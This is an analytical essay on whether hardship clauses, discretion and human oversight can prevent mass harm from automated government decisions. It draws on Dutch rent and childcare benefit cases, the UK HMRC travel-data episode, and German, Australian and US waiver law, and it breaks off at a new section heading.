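# Hardship clauses and human discretion as safeguards against harmful automated administrative decisions

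## How governments automate decisions and how those decisions go wrong

Public authorities use computers to decide very many individual cases, such as whether a family receives a benefit or what fine a driver pays. In most of these cases, a program applies a fixed legal rule to records the state already holds, and no official looks at the file. Some laws contain a hardship clause, which lets the authority depart from a mandatory result when that result would be seriously unfair in view of the rule's purpose. Other laws give officials discretion from the outset. Whether such powers can protect people when an automated system fails in thousands of cases at once depends on how the system works and the kind of failure.

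The Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, paid out 8.1 million benefits worth €21.6 billion in 2025 and served 6.0 million households, according to its *Jaarrapportage 2025*. Staff processed 250,000 calculations by hand. The agency issues about 27 million decisions a year with some 2,700 employees, according to its *Stand van de uitvoering 2025* (2025). That is nearly 10,000 decisions per employee, too many for staff to read every file.

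### One claim from application to repayment

*Het ongemak van complexiteit* (2026), a study of benefit applications by the Dutch inspectorate for tax, benefits and customs (Inspectie belastingen, toeslagen en douane), describes how a tenant applies for the rent benefit. The tenant logs in to an online portal, which received 850,000 of the 1.2 million new applications in 2025, and answers questions one at a time. The program compares the answers with existing records, including the national population register. The tenant must also estimate the year's income, which a seasonal worker or a shopkeeper can only guess. The law requires a different figure from the annual income on a payslip, and agency staff told the inspectorate that this often confuses applicants. The form has no question about savings, although savings above a legal limit disqualify the tenant.

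The program calculates a monthly advance from these entries, and payment begins before anyone knows what the tenant will earn. *Digitale besluitvorming in een mensenwereld* (De Jong and Schouten, 2020) describes how such programs generally work. They collect data from several databases and apply decision rules, which are digital translations of statutes, case law and agency policy. If the databases show that the claimant owes the state money, the program will often deduct the debt from the benefit automatically.

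The benefits agency calculates the final entitlement after the end of the year, when better income figures exist. Those figures come largely from automated decisions. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) found that computers decided some 90% of the 11 million tax returns that the Dutch submit each year, and that the resulting incomes went into a national database used by other agencies. The benefits agency compares the final entitlement with the advances and either pays the difference or demands it back. In 2025, 6.5% of final awards led to a demand for more than €500. Dienst Toeslagen's *Stand van de uitvoering 2026* (2026) describes such recoveries as inherent in a system that works with advances. Repayment demands are therefore routine, and a faulty one looks like any other. A tenant who suspects a mistake has to object, and de Jong and Schouten point out that the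 authority corrects a wrongful recovery only afterwards, at the individual's request.

### Coded rules, risk scores and recommendations

In the rent benefit, coded rules produce the decision itself. A decision is fully automated when no official considers the individual case before the authority issues the result. Dutch child benefit worked largely this way in 2014, when the computer decided 77% of applications, according to Zouridis and colleagues. Civil servants decided the rest, either because the system had flagged possible fraud or because the case had a foreign element and the database lacked the necessary information.

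Governments also use computers to select people for checks, as with that fraud flag. A risk score or a simpler matching rule picks out cases that look suspicious, and an official then investigates. In the United States, the federal tax and securities authorities use such tools to detect wrongdoing, and cities use them to decide where to send building inspectors (Coglianese, 2021, *Administrative Law in the Automated State*). In principle a score does not determine what a person is owed, but how far it does so in practice depends on what the authority does to the person while the check is still open.

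Computers also make recommendations to officials, who remain responsible for the decision and can override the recommendation. Several American states use algorithmic tools in this way when they award Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. De Jong and Schouten want more advisory systems in complex welfare cases, so that a professional can check the person's real situation before the decision becomes final.

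Many agencies combine these uses, which affects whether a human will catch mistakes. Zouridis and colleagues observe that in a modern tax office, software determines which cases reach the staff. An official may therefore have ample legal power to depart from a bad result but never see the case.

### What the law leaves to the official

A mandatory provision fixes the outcome once its conditions are met, while a discretionary power lets an official choose among outcomes. Statutes usually signal the first with "must" and the second with "may". Dutch speeding fines moved from discretionary to mandatory in 1990. Before then, the public prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing could get a reduction. Under the new system, a driver who exceeded the limit by, say, 15 kilometres an hour owed a fixed sum regardless of the circumstances.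 According to *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), the law no longer permitted a reduction for a missing sign.

Mandatory provisions suit computers because they have an if/then structure, which a programmer can turn into a decision tree. A discretionary power, by contrast, may just list the interests an official has to weigh. Marlies van Eck, a researcher in technology and tax law, told Radboud University's online magazine, Radboud Recharge, that statutes often use phrases such as "if reasonable" and seldom specify every step of a process, while an algorithm needs every step specified. Legislators have often rewritten laws in more detail so that agencies can automate them. As a result, some of the rigidity people attribute to computers is now in the law itself.

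### How discretion moved to the designers

Bovens and Zouridis traced this development in two Dutch agencies, one that collected traffic fines and one that paid student grants. They distinguished three stages, and the history of the grants office shows how discretion changed in each.

The office began as a street-level bureaucracy, meaning that its staff dealt with citizens directly and had substantial freedom in how they treated them. Officials decided whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough for a grant, and how much to pay. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were doing. The ministry regarded a grant as a favour more than a right. Officials gave girls less than boys, reasoning that girls could sew their own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who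 could afford a car could pay for an education.

Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step required the office to standardise the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgement. By the early 1980s they still formally assessed each application, but they could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposed decision. A new statute in 1986 laid down the assessment in detail and completed the change to a screen-level bureaucracy. Clerks typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

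From about 1996 the clerks began to disappear as well, because applicants could enter their own data. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles ordinary cases. Discretion has moved to the designers, lawyers and programmers who maintain the system. They choose which definition to use and how to make a vague term precise enough to compute, and each choice applies to everybody. In the student grant system, they coded the rules on travel expenses according to a reading of the statute that an administrative court later rejected.

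Bovens and Zouridis confined their argument to agencies that process routine legal decisions in bulk, and later research has qualified it even there. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar which found that operational staff kept some hidden freedom of choice, and they note that officials in complex areas can still influence a result through the information they enter. De Jong and Schouten describe officials who entered "Stadhuisplein 1", an address on the town hall square, for homeless people whom the system would otherwise have excluded. This is a form of discretion, but it depends on a sympathetic official making a false entry. The system designers' choices have also become harder to inspect. In the child benefit and income tax systems of 2015 and 2016, even the agencies' own IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process.

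The old grants office also explains why so many people welcomed automation, since a program does not take the car into account. Zouridis and colleagues, who also criticize these systems, accept that automation has made large agencies faster and more equitable and has removed individual officials' prejudices from the allocation of benefits. Van Eck mentioned South American students who liked being a number in the Dutch system, because a number reveals less than a surname. Coglianese argues that much of administrative law exists to control officials' discretion, and that automation can do this more reliably than supervising thousands of employees. Bovens and Zouridis also cite some research in comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully, while most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and officials relied on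 it too much.

Anyone proposing to give officials more freedom has to consider that record, because an official could use the same freedom to help a student in trouble or to cut the grant of a student who owns a car.

### Hard outcomes, wrong outcomes and systemic errors

Equal treatment is less valuable when the treatment is bad, and it can be bad in two ways that need different remedies. Suppose a statute grants rent benefit only to tenants with savings of at most €30,000 on 1 January. Anna has €30,050 in the bank that morning because she doesn't pay for her father's funeral until two days later. The bank reports the correct balance, the program applies the correct limit, and Anna loses €3,600 in benefit for the year. This is a hard outcome, one that follows correctly from the rule and the facts but is unfair to the person.

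Bram and his sister share an account that holds €40,000. Half of it is his, and he has no other savings. The statute counts only his share, which puts him well below the limit, but the program counts the whole balance and rejects his claim. This is a wrong outcome, meaning one that the law does not support because the data, the program or the method of calculation is faulty.

Real systems produce both harsh and wrong outcomes. Dienst Toeslagen reports that Dutch claimants who slightly exceed the asset limit can lose the whole benefit, as Anna did. The same agency's 2025 report describes couples who are still married on paper but live apart. The law treats them as partners, so a parent who pays all the household costs alone may not receive the benefits that fit that situation. Wrong outcomes are harder to notice. When a landlord, a childcare provider or a public register supplies incorrect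 information, the error directly affects the benefit amount.

An official can lawfully help Anna only with a legal power to depart from the statute. Bram needs no exception, because applying the statute correctly would give him what he is owed. But Anna and Bram may receive identical letters, and neither can tell from the letter which kind of problem they have. Sometimes even the agency does not know. Until the court ruled on the travel expenses in the student grant system, an affected student's result could be mistaken for a correct application of the law.

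A further problem is systemic error, in which a single fault produces wrong or hard outcomes in many cases at once. The programmer who wrote the line about joint accounts made one mistake, but the program repeats it for every claimant who shares an account, perhaps 30,000 people, and may do so overnight. A careless official in the old grants office could mishandle only the files on one desk. The fault need not lie in the software. If the legislature sets the asset limit badly, a program that works perfectly will still treat every tenant just above the limit as Anna was treated. Systemic errors were behind the Dutch childcare benefit affair, in which the authorities demanded ruinous repayments from parents, and Robodebt, the Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts from averaged income.

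Errors spread further when agencies' systems are connected. A change in a Dutch citizen's personal record reaches every connected agency within 24 hours, van Eck told Radboud Recharge, and a mistaken entry spreads just as quickly. Zouridis and colleagues found that some systems could not delete a decision once they had stored it as a code and passed it on. If the agency later withdrew the decision, it could only attach a note saying the entry was inaccurate.

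When a government uses faulty data to choose whom to check, it can harm many people. In 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), used Home Office flight data to look for families who had left the country while still claiming child benefit. At first it suspended payments immediately, without notifying the families, according to the parliamentary Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*. The travel records included airline bookings that nobody had used, so a cancelled holiday could look like emigration. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that more than 17,000 families wrongly lost their payments.

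HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries in the first rollout, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), and by January 2026 it had reinstated payments in over 70% of the initial cases and changed its approach. It still estimated a return of £14 for every pound spent, so the financial results would not have revealed the scale of the mistake. The travel data gave HMRC only a reason to ask questions, but HMRC stopped payments before asking them, so families lost money on suspicion alone. Most of these families had been entitled to the money all along, so they did not need leniency.

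## What a hardship clause is and what it would have to do

When a statute leaves officials no choice, they need a legal basis for leniency, which a hardship clause can provide. Dutch government lawyers draft legislation using instructions called the *Aanwijzingen voor de regelgeving*, from the KCBR, a government knowledge centre on policy and legislation. Under these instructions, a hardship clause applies a demanding test. The mandatory result must, in view of the rule's purpose, amount to an *onbillijkheid van overwegende aard*, an unfairness of an overriding kind. Lawyers at the firm De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek call the clause an emergency button in an opinion annexed to a Dutch parliamentary paper.

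### The elements of the definition

A hardship clause is meant for cases where the law itself dictates the outcome. The law required that Anna lose her rent benefit over the money for her father's funeral, but it did not dictate Bram's outcome, which came from the program miscounting his joint account. If an official used a hardship clause to pay Bram, the official would be treating money he was legally entitled to as a favour, and the program would go on counting joint accounts in full.

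The official then has to compare the result with the purpose of the rule. In the Dutch model text, drafters name that purpose in the clause and specify as exactly as they can which articles the clause covers. Suppose the asset limit exists to keep rent benefit from people who can pay their own rent. Anna's €30,050 was effectively already spent, so refusing her does little to serve that purpose. A tenant with the same balance who was saving for a car would have a much weaker case, despite losing the same €3,600.

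The unfairness must also be overriding. According to the KCBR instructions, a clause should not cover consequences that one could reasonably accept, particularly those that the legislature deliberately intended. This leaves room for dispute, because a legislature that sets a limit knows that some people will be just above it. The agency can tell Anna that her loss is an intended result of the rule. She can answer that parliament foresaw tenants with slightly too much money, but not one who would pay a funeral bill two days after the reference date. Whether the clause helps her depends on how narrowly one describes the circumstance that parliament had to foresee.

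Foreseeability also separates a hardship clause from an exemption. Legislators who create an exemption already know which kinds of cases they want to exclude, while those who add a hardship clause expect some cases to go wrong without knowing which. The instructions urge drafters to use hardship clauses sparingly. They assume that authorities will mostly apply the clauses to individuals, but allow their use for a group that the authority can concretely identify. Once a pattern of exceptions has settled, the government should put it into legislation, so the instructions recommend periodic evaluation.

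### How it differs from other safeguards

Several other legal devices can spare a person a bad result. They do different things for Anna and for Bram.

| Safeguard | What it allows | Anna (lawful but unfair result) | Bram (unlawful result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship clause | The authority departs from a mandatory result | Can give her the benefit | Does not fit, since the law already entitles him |
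| Discretionary power | The official chooses among outcomes from the start | Can give her the benefit | Helps only if the official notices the error |
| Proportionality review | An authority or court asks whether the harm is excessive in relation to the aim | Helps if the law leaves a choice | Unnecessary once someone finds the error |
| Waiver | The authority gives up a debt that it treats as legally owed | Can cancel a repayment but not grant a benefit | Can cancel a repayment but leaves the wrong decision in place |
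| Appeal | A reviewer or court checks the decision against the law | Fails unless the law contains an exception | Succeeds if he can show the error |
| Human oversight | A person checks the computer's output and can override it | Gives no power to depart from the statute | Can correct the result before the agency sends it |

Hardship clauses are easy to confuse with discretionary powers because both use the word "may", but under a hardship clause a fixed answer applies unless the case is exceptional. Under the KCBR instructions, drafters should consider discretion first. They should generally prefer it where an authority can withdraw or change an earlier decision, because the authority can then judge whether doing so is proportionate.

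A Dutch case shows how little a waiver may change. Becker (2024) collects the judgments in *Combinoot evenredigheidstoetsing bij gebonden bevoegdheden op grond van wetten in formele zin*. A woman in Amsterdam lived with her young son at her father's address. The benefits act treated her father as her partner, because two adults who share a registered address with a child of one of them count as partners unless one rents from the other under a written contract. The agency recalculated her benefits and demanded money back. In May 2022 it waived the repayment because of her special circumstances, but it still refused her healthcare benefit for May to November 2021, arguing that the statute left no room for a proportionality test. The district court saw no reason to ignore the circumstances that had excused the debt when deciding on the benefit, and it awarded her the money. The Council of State,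 the highest court in such cases, disagreed in August 2023. It said the legislature had chosen a definition of partner that the agency could apply from objective data, without examining how people actually lived. This makes the definition easy to automate, but it also excludes the facts that made her case hard.

Human oversight has the opposite gap. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that a human overseer can disregard or reverse the output. An overseer could use that ability to help Bram but not Anna, because the decision to refuse her followed the statute. How often overseers intervene is an empirical question.

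### German, Australian and American wordings

German tax offices can grant equity relief at two points. When they assess a tax, they may set it lower or leave out an item that would increase it, and after the assessment they may remit what the taxpayer owes. Haufe (2019), a commentary on wage tax, explains that both decisions are discretionary and depend on unfairness in the individual case. The accounting firm PwC translates the remission provision in *Waiver of late payment penalties on grounds of the statutory concessionary rule*. It covers claims whose collection "would be unreasonable given the circumstances" and also allows refunds of money already paid. PwC describes the case of a married couple who sought relief from about €144,000 in late-payment penalties on a tax assessment that the office had later reversed.

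The unfairness can lie in the tax itself or in the taxpayer's situation. In a 2024 ruling published by Gesetze Bayern (2024), the state's legal database, the Bavarian higher administrative court accepted the first ground where collecting the tax follows the statute but conflicts so strongly with the legislature's own value judgments that it appears unfair. Taxpayers who plead personal hardship must disclose their income and assets fully and promptly. The standard is strict. In one case, an heir lost a tax concession for inherited businesses because the business became insolvent and closed, and she asked the tax office to waive €10,230.78 in inheritance tax. The Federal Fiscal Court held, in a judgment on the legal database Omnilex (2010), that the insolvency was not a substantive ground for relief.

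German law also largely limits this relief to individual cases. The finance ministry had issued a decree that spared companies tax on the paper profits that arise when creditors forgive their debts in a rescue. In BFH's *Beschl. vom 28.11.2016* (2016), which arose from a taxpayer's case, the Grand Senate of the Federal Fiscal Court held that the decree violated the principle that the administration must follow the law. WTS's *Tax Weekly* (2017) summarises the court's reasoning that the ministry had made a structural correction to the statute by declaring a whole class of profits unfair to tax. WTS adds that the ruling does not outlaw every nationwide instruction on equity relief. Still, a ministry that thinks a tax rule is unfair to everyone it affects has to ask parliament to change it.

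The Australian Social Security Act 1991 allows the government to waive a benefit debt if there are "special circumstances (other than financial hardship alone)" that make a waiver desirable. The debt must not result from anyone knowingly making a false statement or breaking the Act, and waiving it must be more appropriate than writing it off, which only suspends collection. In the leading case, *Beadle* (1984), the Administrative Appeals Tribunal described special circumstances as unusual, uncommon or exceptional. A fault that harms thousands of people in the same way is hard to fit within that description, because each person's case looks less unusual as the number of people harmed grows.

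American law sets a stronger test for Social Security overpayments. The government may not recover an overpayment from a person who is without fault if recovery would defeat the purpose of the programme or "be against equity and good conscience". An official who finds these conditions met must waive recovery. Under the regulations, recovery defeats the programme's purpose when it takes income that the person needs for ordinary living expenses. It is against equity and good conscience mainly when the person has relied on the money and is now worse off as a result. The regulations give the example of a widow who enrolled her daughter in a private school because the monthly benefits made it possible, and learned almost a year later that neither of them had been entitled to any benefits.

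Poverty can justify relief in Germany, cannot do so by itself in Australia, and in the United States matters for the programme's purpose but not for equity and good conscience. A difference that matters more for mass harm is that the Australian and American provisions act on debts. When a faulty system refuses someone a benefit, there is no debt for an official to waive.

### Why laws make room for exceptions

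The usual justification for such clauses goes back to Aristotle. In book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he argues that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is right in every case. The legislator covers the usual case, knowing that this will sometimes produce error. When a case does not fit the law, it is right to correct the omission and decide as the legislator would have done if present. Aristotle calls this correction equity, and compares it to the lead ruler used by builders on Lesbos, which bent to the shape of the stone. In the *Rhetoric* he gives the example of a law that punishes wounding with an iron instrument. A man who strikes someone while wearing a ring is guilty under the written law, but in equity he should be acquitted.

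Aristotle's argument fits Anna's case well, and it explains why the Dutch clause refers to the rule's purpose and to unforeseen cases. But it depends on the rule being right most of the time. Discretion, like the lead rule that bends to fit each stone, is useful when cases differ. When a rule or a program is wrong for 30,000 people in the same way, officials who correct it case by case have to make the same correction 30,000 times.

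In Germany, a hardship exception can be a constitutional requirement. In November 2019, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on sanctions against unemployed people who received basic income support. When a claimant breached a duty, for instance by refusing a job, job centres had to cut the standard benefit by 30% for three months. They had to cut it by 60% for a repeated breach and entirely after that, also for three months each time. Because the benefit secures the minimum for a dignified existence, the court applied a strict proportionality test. It accepted that the state may demand cooperation and may cut the benefit by 30% to enforce it, but objected that the cut was mandatory even where it would cause exceptional hardship and lasted three months even if the claimant began to cooperate. The cuts of 60% and 100% also failed the test. Until parliament passed a new law, job centres could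 still impose the 30% cut but no longer had to in cases of exceptional hardship.

Ranchordás (2022), in *Empathy in the Digital Administrative State*, observes that officials used to forgive some of the mistakes people make on official forms, especially first mistakes by people who were old, ill, poor or bad at reading. Automated systems apply the rule regardless. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud was more likely than a human to treat a small mistake as a sign of fraud. Ranchordás therefore proposes a duty of administrative empathy, meaning that authorities should gather several perspectives on what citizens need. Before a decision, the duty would govern whether an authority automates a service and how it designs the forms and platforms. After a decision, it would require the authority to collect information the automated system had missed, so that people who erred in good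 faith could get a second chance.

Ranchordás limits her proposal by saying that empathy should not create room for individualised justice or regular exceptions. She also cites Brenner Fissell's account of the main objection, that an adjudicator's feelings bring unauthorised and often elitist considerations into the law. That objection has some force, given that the head of the Dutch grants office concluded that a student with a car could pay for an education. But Ranchordás identifies a gap in hardship clauses, which let an official depart from a result but do not help the official learn that a person is in trouble. A duty to gather information would at least address that gap.

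### The rent benefit claim filed one day late

In August 2020 a recently retired Dutchman was looking for cheaper housing because he could no longer afford his rent. Social landlords kept turning him down, and on 28 August he learned that this was because the housing association had recorded his income as higher than it was. With the correct figure, he would also have qualified for rent benefit for 2019. To apply, he had to get his basic rent, excluding service charges, from others. He had never claimed a benefit before and needed help with the online form. He applied on 2 September, and the agency rejected the claim as a day late because the law required him to apply before 1 September.

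The benefits act has a hardship clause, but the district court in 2022 and the Council of State in 2023 both held that it did not apply in this case. The clause, which Becker reproduces with the judgments, authorises the minister, in agreement with other ministers, to adopt policy rules for cases or groups of cases in which the act leads to an unfairness of an overriding kind. The employee handling the man's file therefore cannot use it to accept a late claim.

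The act also contains a proportionality article, under which the harm of a decision may not be out of proportion to its aims. But the article requires the agency to weigh interests only to the extent that no statute restricts this, and the deadline was such a restriction. The district court could not set the deadline aside on general grounds either, because the Dutch constitution forbids judges to test acts of parliament against the constitution or general legal principles. The court relied instead on an exception that lets judges disregard a statutory provision when special circumstances arise that the legislature did not take into account. It reasoned that the legislature could not have considered in 2004 how far digitalisation would go, and seemed to have overlooked that applicants might have to wait for information from a landlord. It noted that the benefit was worth more than €1,500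 and would allow the man to stay in his home, and it ordered the agency to decide again without holding the missed deadline against him.

The agency appealed and won. The Council of State reasoned that a mandatory deadline by its nature takes rights away from people who miss it, even if this harms them, and that the legislature must have known this. The 2004 explanatory memorandum mentioned digital applications, the time it takes to collect information, and the option of filing an incomplete form. Because the legislature had foreseen the circumstances, the court did not consider whether the result was disproportionate.

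Anna would face the same argument about foresight, and the judgments show how much depends on it. The district court asked whether parliament had thought of someone in this man's position, while the Council of State asked whether parliament knew the effects of deadlines. Under the Council of State's approach, the more predictable a hardship is, the weaker the claim to relief, so people harmed by a rule that is predictably harsh on thousands would probably struggle to get relief.

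Until June 2024, the government's instructions told drafters to include no hardship clause unless they had reason to expect overriding unfairness. The amendment in the official gazette, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister-President, Minister van Algemene Zaken van 20 juni 2024* (2024), reversed the wording, so that drafters now include a clause if they have such a reason. It also tells them to look first for other ways to prevent disproportionate decisions, such as setting different fines for different categories of offence or making the outcome depend on how far the person was at fault. Another example could have come from the retired man's file, namely giving the authority a power, instead of a duty, to reject late applications.

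### Five conditions for preventing mass harm

The man whose claim was a day late needed one exception, but preventing harm to thousands of people is a larger task. The argument that a hardship clause or a discretionary power can do it depends on five separate claims.

1. **The law contains the exception, and agencies and courts read it that way.** The Dutch benefits act had a hardship clause, a proportionality article and a mandatory deadline, and the deadline prevailed.
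2. **The computer system gives effect to the exception.** If the program sends a rejection as soon as the date is wrong, a power to accept late claims makes no difference to the letter that people receive.
3. **Affected people reach an official who can use the power.** Authorities often wait for a request. The Dutch employee insurance agency, in UWV's *Verdiepingsnotitie bij de notitie Regels zijn regels*, takes the view that it need not look for urgent reasons to make an exception unless the person raises them or the circumstances point to an exceptional case. Applicants who invoke the hardship clause for legal aid in family cases need a signed form and details of their savings, income and spending, according to the Raad voor Rechtsbijstand's *Hardheidsclausule personen- en familierecht*.
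4. **The official departs from the result when it is bad.** The official has to recognise the problem, distrust what the screen shows and be willing to justify an exception.
5. **These departures lead to correction of the fault.** Someone has to notice that the exceptions have a common cause and change the rule, the data or the program for everybody, including those who never complained.

The last condition matters most when the harm is large. Suppose 30,000 tenants lose their rent benefit because of a badly set asset limit, one in ten of them reaches an official, and officials make an exception in half of those cases. That helps 1,500 people and leaves 28,500 without the money. Even if officials granted every request, 27,000 tenants would still get nothing unless the exceptions led the agency or the legislature to correct the limit. If an auditor or a journalist found the fault independently,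 the clause would not be what prevented the harm. The following sections test the five conditions in turn.

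## The Dutch childcare benefit and the missing exception in the law

Before October 2019, a Dutch parent who had made a small mistake with the childcare benefit could lose it for the whole year and have to repay everything. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims of the way it ran the scheme. The statute contained a hardship clause, though a very narrow one, and on 23 October 2019 the highest administrative court changed its reading of the law without any change to the statute. These facts complicate the common explanation that officials and judges could not help because parliament had left a hardship clause out of the law. If that were the whole explanation, the affair would simply be a failure of the first condition, that the law contain an exception.

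### How a shortfall of €500 became a debt of €12,000

The state pays a percentage of a family's childcare costs, depending on income, and the parents pay the rest. In 2018, 630,000 parents received €2.6 billion, according to Van Ettekoven (2021) in *Tussen wet en recht*. Bart Jan van Ettekoven was president of the judicial division of the Council of State, which hears final appeals about benefits, and he was replying to a parliamentary inquiry that had condemned the division's rulings. As with the rent benefit, parents receive advances first, and he explains that the strict check comes only after they have spent the money.

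Suppose Carla's childcare costs €15,000 in a year and the state subsidises 80% of it, or €12,000. Her children attended all year, but she has paid only €2,500 of her own €3,000 share, so the childcare centre received €14,500. How much of the subsidy she must repay depends on how the agency treats the missing €500.

| | All or nothing | Proportionate |
|---|---|---|
| Costs the agency accepts | €0 | €14,500 |
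| Benefit due (80%) | €0 | €11,600 |
| Advance already paid | €12,000 | €12,000 |
| Repayment | €12,000 | €400 |
| What Carla has spent on childcare after repaying | €14,500 | €2,900 |

Until 2019 the agency applied the all-or-nothing method in two steps. It first decided whether Carla had any right to the benefit. The Childcare Act set the conditions, but according to Van Ettekoven the legislature had not made clear what should happen if a later check showed that a parent had broken them. In 2011 the court ruled that the conditions were mandatory in every case. Any breach, however small, meant the parent had no right to the benefit, so Carla's entitlement fell to zero.

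The agency then recovered the money under article 26 of the general benefits act (Awir in Dutch). If a revised benefit left an amount to recover, the claimant owed that amount "in its entirety". The court read this as requiring the agency to collect the full sum, whatever the consequences for the family.

Most of Carla's debt comes from how the Childcare Act was read. If the agency had calculated her entitlement proportionately, article 26 would have required her to repay the full €400, which she could probably have managed.

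### How the court changed course

Van Ettekoven explains the strict reading partly by the fraud in many of the cases that reached the judges between 2008 and 2014. Some childminding agencies submitted many applications in parents' names and manipulated the records of the parents' own contributions. When these businesses went bankrupt and their owners disappeared, the parents had to pay. He also mentions the "Bulgarian fraud", a benefits scandal that received heavy press coverage. That scandal broke in 2013, so it can help explain why the court kept reading the law strictly, but not why it started doing so in 2011.

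The political mood was severe. In May 2013 Frans Weekers, then state secretary for finance, told parliament that tougher measures would in practice also affect well-meaning citizens. He wrote that fighting fraud would more often have to take priority over serving citizens.

In 2013 and 2014 the Rotterdam district court calculated the benefit proportionately, and it repeatedly told the Council of State that its case law had disproportionate effects. The Council of State refused to adopt this approach, and the other ten district courts did not follow Rotterdam. From 2015 the Council of State softened some of the harshest practices, for example by limiting recovery to five years and stopping the agency from demanding money back over rounding differences. But most families gained little from these corrections, because few parents ever appealed and the judges also brought about settlements that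 do not appear in the published case law.

In October 2019 the court reversed itself in two rulings, one about entitlement and one about recovery. The parents in the entitlement case had received €15,937 a year in 2014 and 2015, but could not account for €2,174.30 in the first year and €8,016 in the second. Under the old reading they would have owed the whole €31,874, although they could account for about two thirds of it. The court now ordered the agency to make both the reduction and the recovery proportionate to the nature and seriousness of the breach, and therefore to the sum that the parents could not explain. Van Ettekoven adds that the shortfalls were substantial and that the agency could impose consequences for them.

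The judges had considered two legal routes. The first was to let the proportionality principle override mandatory provisions in an act of parliament, which Van Ettekoven believes no Dutch court had ever done. They chose the second, which was to decide that the provisions had left the agency some choice after all, so that the ordinary duty to act proportionately applied. Van Ettekoven thinks the new reading suits the Childcare Act but does not fit easily with the text of article 26. He calls it an emergency measure that the court could not simply repeat. In 2023 the same court did not repeat it for the retired man who had applied for rent benefit one day late.

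### What happened to the hardship clause

The government drafted the Awir in 2004 to bring benefits for rent, healthcare and childcare under common definitions and procedures. The first draft contained a broad hardship clause, according to *Wetsvoorstel Algemene wet inkomensafhankelijke regelingen* (2004), a letter of advice from the Dutch council for the judiciary (Raad voor de rechtspraak). Article 43 of the draft allowed the finance minister, in agreement with the social affairs minister, to relieve unfairness of an overriding kind in particular cases or groups of cases. People could object to these decisions and appeal to a court. The council warned that the clause might cause conflicts and frequent appeals, depending on how officials used it. It did not ask the government to remove the clause, and said it could not yet estimate the effect on the courts.

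The hardship clause was gone by the time the bill reached the Council of State (Raad van State), which advises the government on legislation and also hears appeals. In its advisory role, the Raad van State (2004) objected that mass processes, including childcare, could not do without a hardship provision. When an agency applies one set of rules to millions of households, some of them will almost certainly be in situations that the drafters did not imagine. This is a reason for large agencies to allow exceptions, even though exceptions may seem better suited to small agencies with time for each file.

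In a second opinion, on a companion bill, the Raad van State (2004) advised the government to keep the hardship clauses already in the separate benefit laws. It reasoned that granting hardship exceptions was mostly a policy matter for the responsible ministers, and it wanted the government to write settled exceptions into the law. This advice would have changed nothing for childcare, because the Childcare Act had no hardship clause.

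In its reply, published with the July advice of the Raad van State, the government said it had considered a hardship clause and decided against it. It argued that a bill meant to create uniform concepts and administration had in principle no room for a provision allowing exceptions. It also pointed out that the new law took its definitions of income and assets from tax law, which had its own hardship clause, so relief granted by the tax authorities would carry over to benefits. It also cited the judiciary's warning about litigation.

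The tax argument shows that the government was thinking of unfairness in how income is calculated. If the tax rules produced an absurd figure for Carla's income, the tax clause could correct it, and her benefit would be adjusted to match. But her problem was a missing payment to the childcare centre, which the tax clause did not cover.

The government also removed the clause in the rent subsidy law that had allowed exceptions, including some concerning the people who shared the tenant's home. It saw no further need for these because the Awir defined partners more objectively. The Amsterdam woman whose father counted as her partner later lost her healthcare benefit under such a definition.

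According to the upper house committee report *Verslag van de vaste commissies voor Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (Eerste Kamer, 2005), Labour senators were still not reassured in June 2005 about how many people would risk having to repay money. But the one exception that members of the lower house proposed concerned a different problem. Omtzigt and Weekers, who later wrote the 2013 letter on fraud, tabled an amendment for cases in which the asset test excluded people from a benefit against the legislature's intention. Their example was a foster child's savings. The amendment would let ministers grant relief by regulation, and only to groups of cases.

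A hardship clause of this kind became article 47 of the act. Ministers relied on it in December 2005, when they issued a set of implementing rules, Staatscourant's *Uitvoeringsregeling Algemene wet inkomensafhankelijke regelingen* (2005). The narrow clause survives as the second paragraph of the article in the amended act in Staatsblad (2020), the official journal of Dutch legislation. It covers the asset test and two specific provisions on the healthcare benefit and the child budget, a benefit for families with children. Anna, who was €50 over the asset limit because of a funeral bill, could have benefited if ministers had adopted a regulation for people in her position. The clause could not have helped Carla, because the childcare benefit has no asset test.

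This explains why accounts of the affair disagree. Van Ettekoven writes that the law contained no hardship clause, which was true in practice for childcare. The government's explanatory memorandum to the 2020 act, Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2020), correctly describes an extension of an existing clause, but a later passage says that the legal means to resolve unforeseen unfairness had not existed before.

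The extended clause, the same one as in the retired man's case, took effect in July 2020 and applies to all the benefits under the act. Only ministers can use it. If the finance ministry refuses a claimant's request for a policy rule, the claimant cannot appeal against the refusal, only against the underlying benefit decision. The government expected few requests. It budgeted €5 million a year for the changes to its hardship policy, in a system that paid out €12.8 billion in 2018.

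The act created a separate hardship scheme for past victims, because the agency could normally revise a final decision in a parent's favour only within five years. An advisory committee had suggested helping only parents with at least €10,000 at stake in a year, with an exception for distressing cases below that sum. The government set the threshold at €1,500 so that poorer families could qualify. In its advice on the bill, the Council of State accepted that the government wanted to help, but warned that the scheme could set a precedent for other old decisions and that the lower threshold increased this risk (Raad van State, 2020).

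The government expected about 28,000 parents to apply, with or without a valid claim, and the whole recovery operation to take two years and some 500 full-time staff. It also admitted in the Tweede Kamer memorandum that the agency probably lacked some of the records it needed for 2005 to 2009, and that parents might no longer have theirs. Some of the parents who suffered earliest might therefore be unable to prove it. If the law had included an exception in 2005, the agency would not have had to reconstruct their cases.

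### The dispute over what the law required

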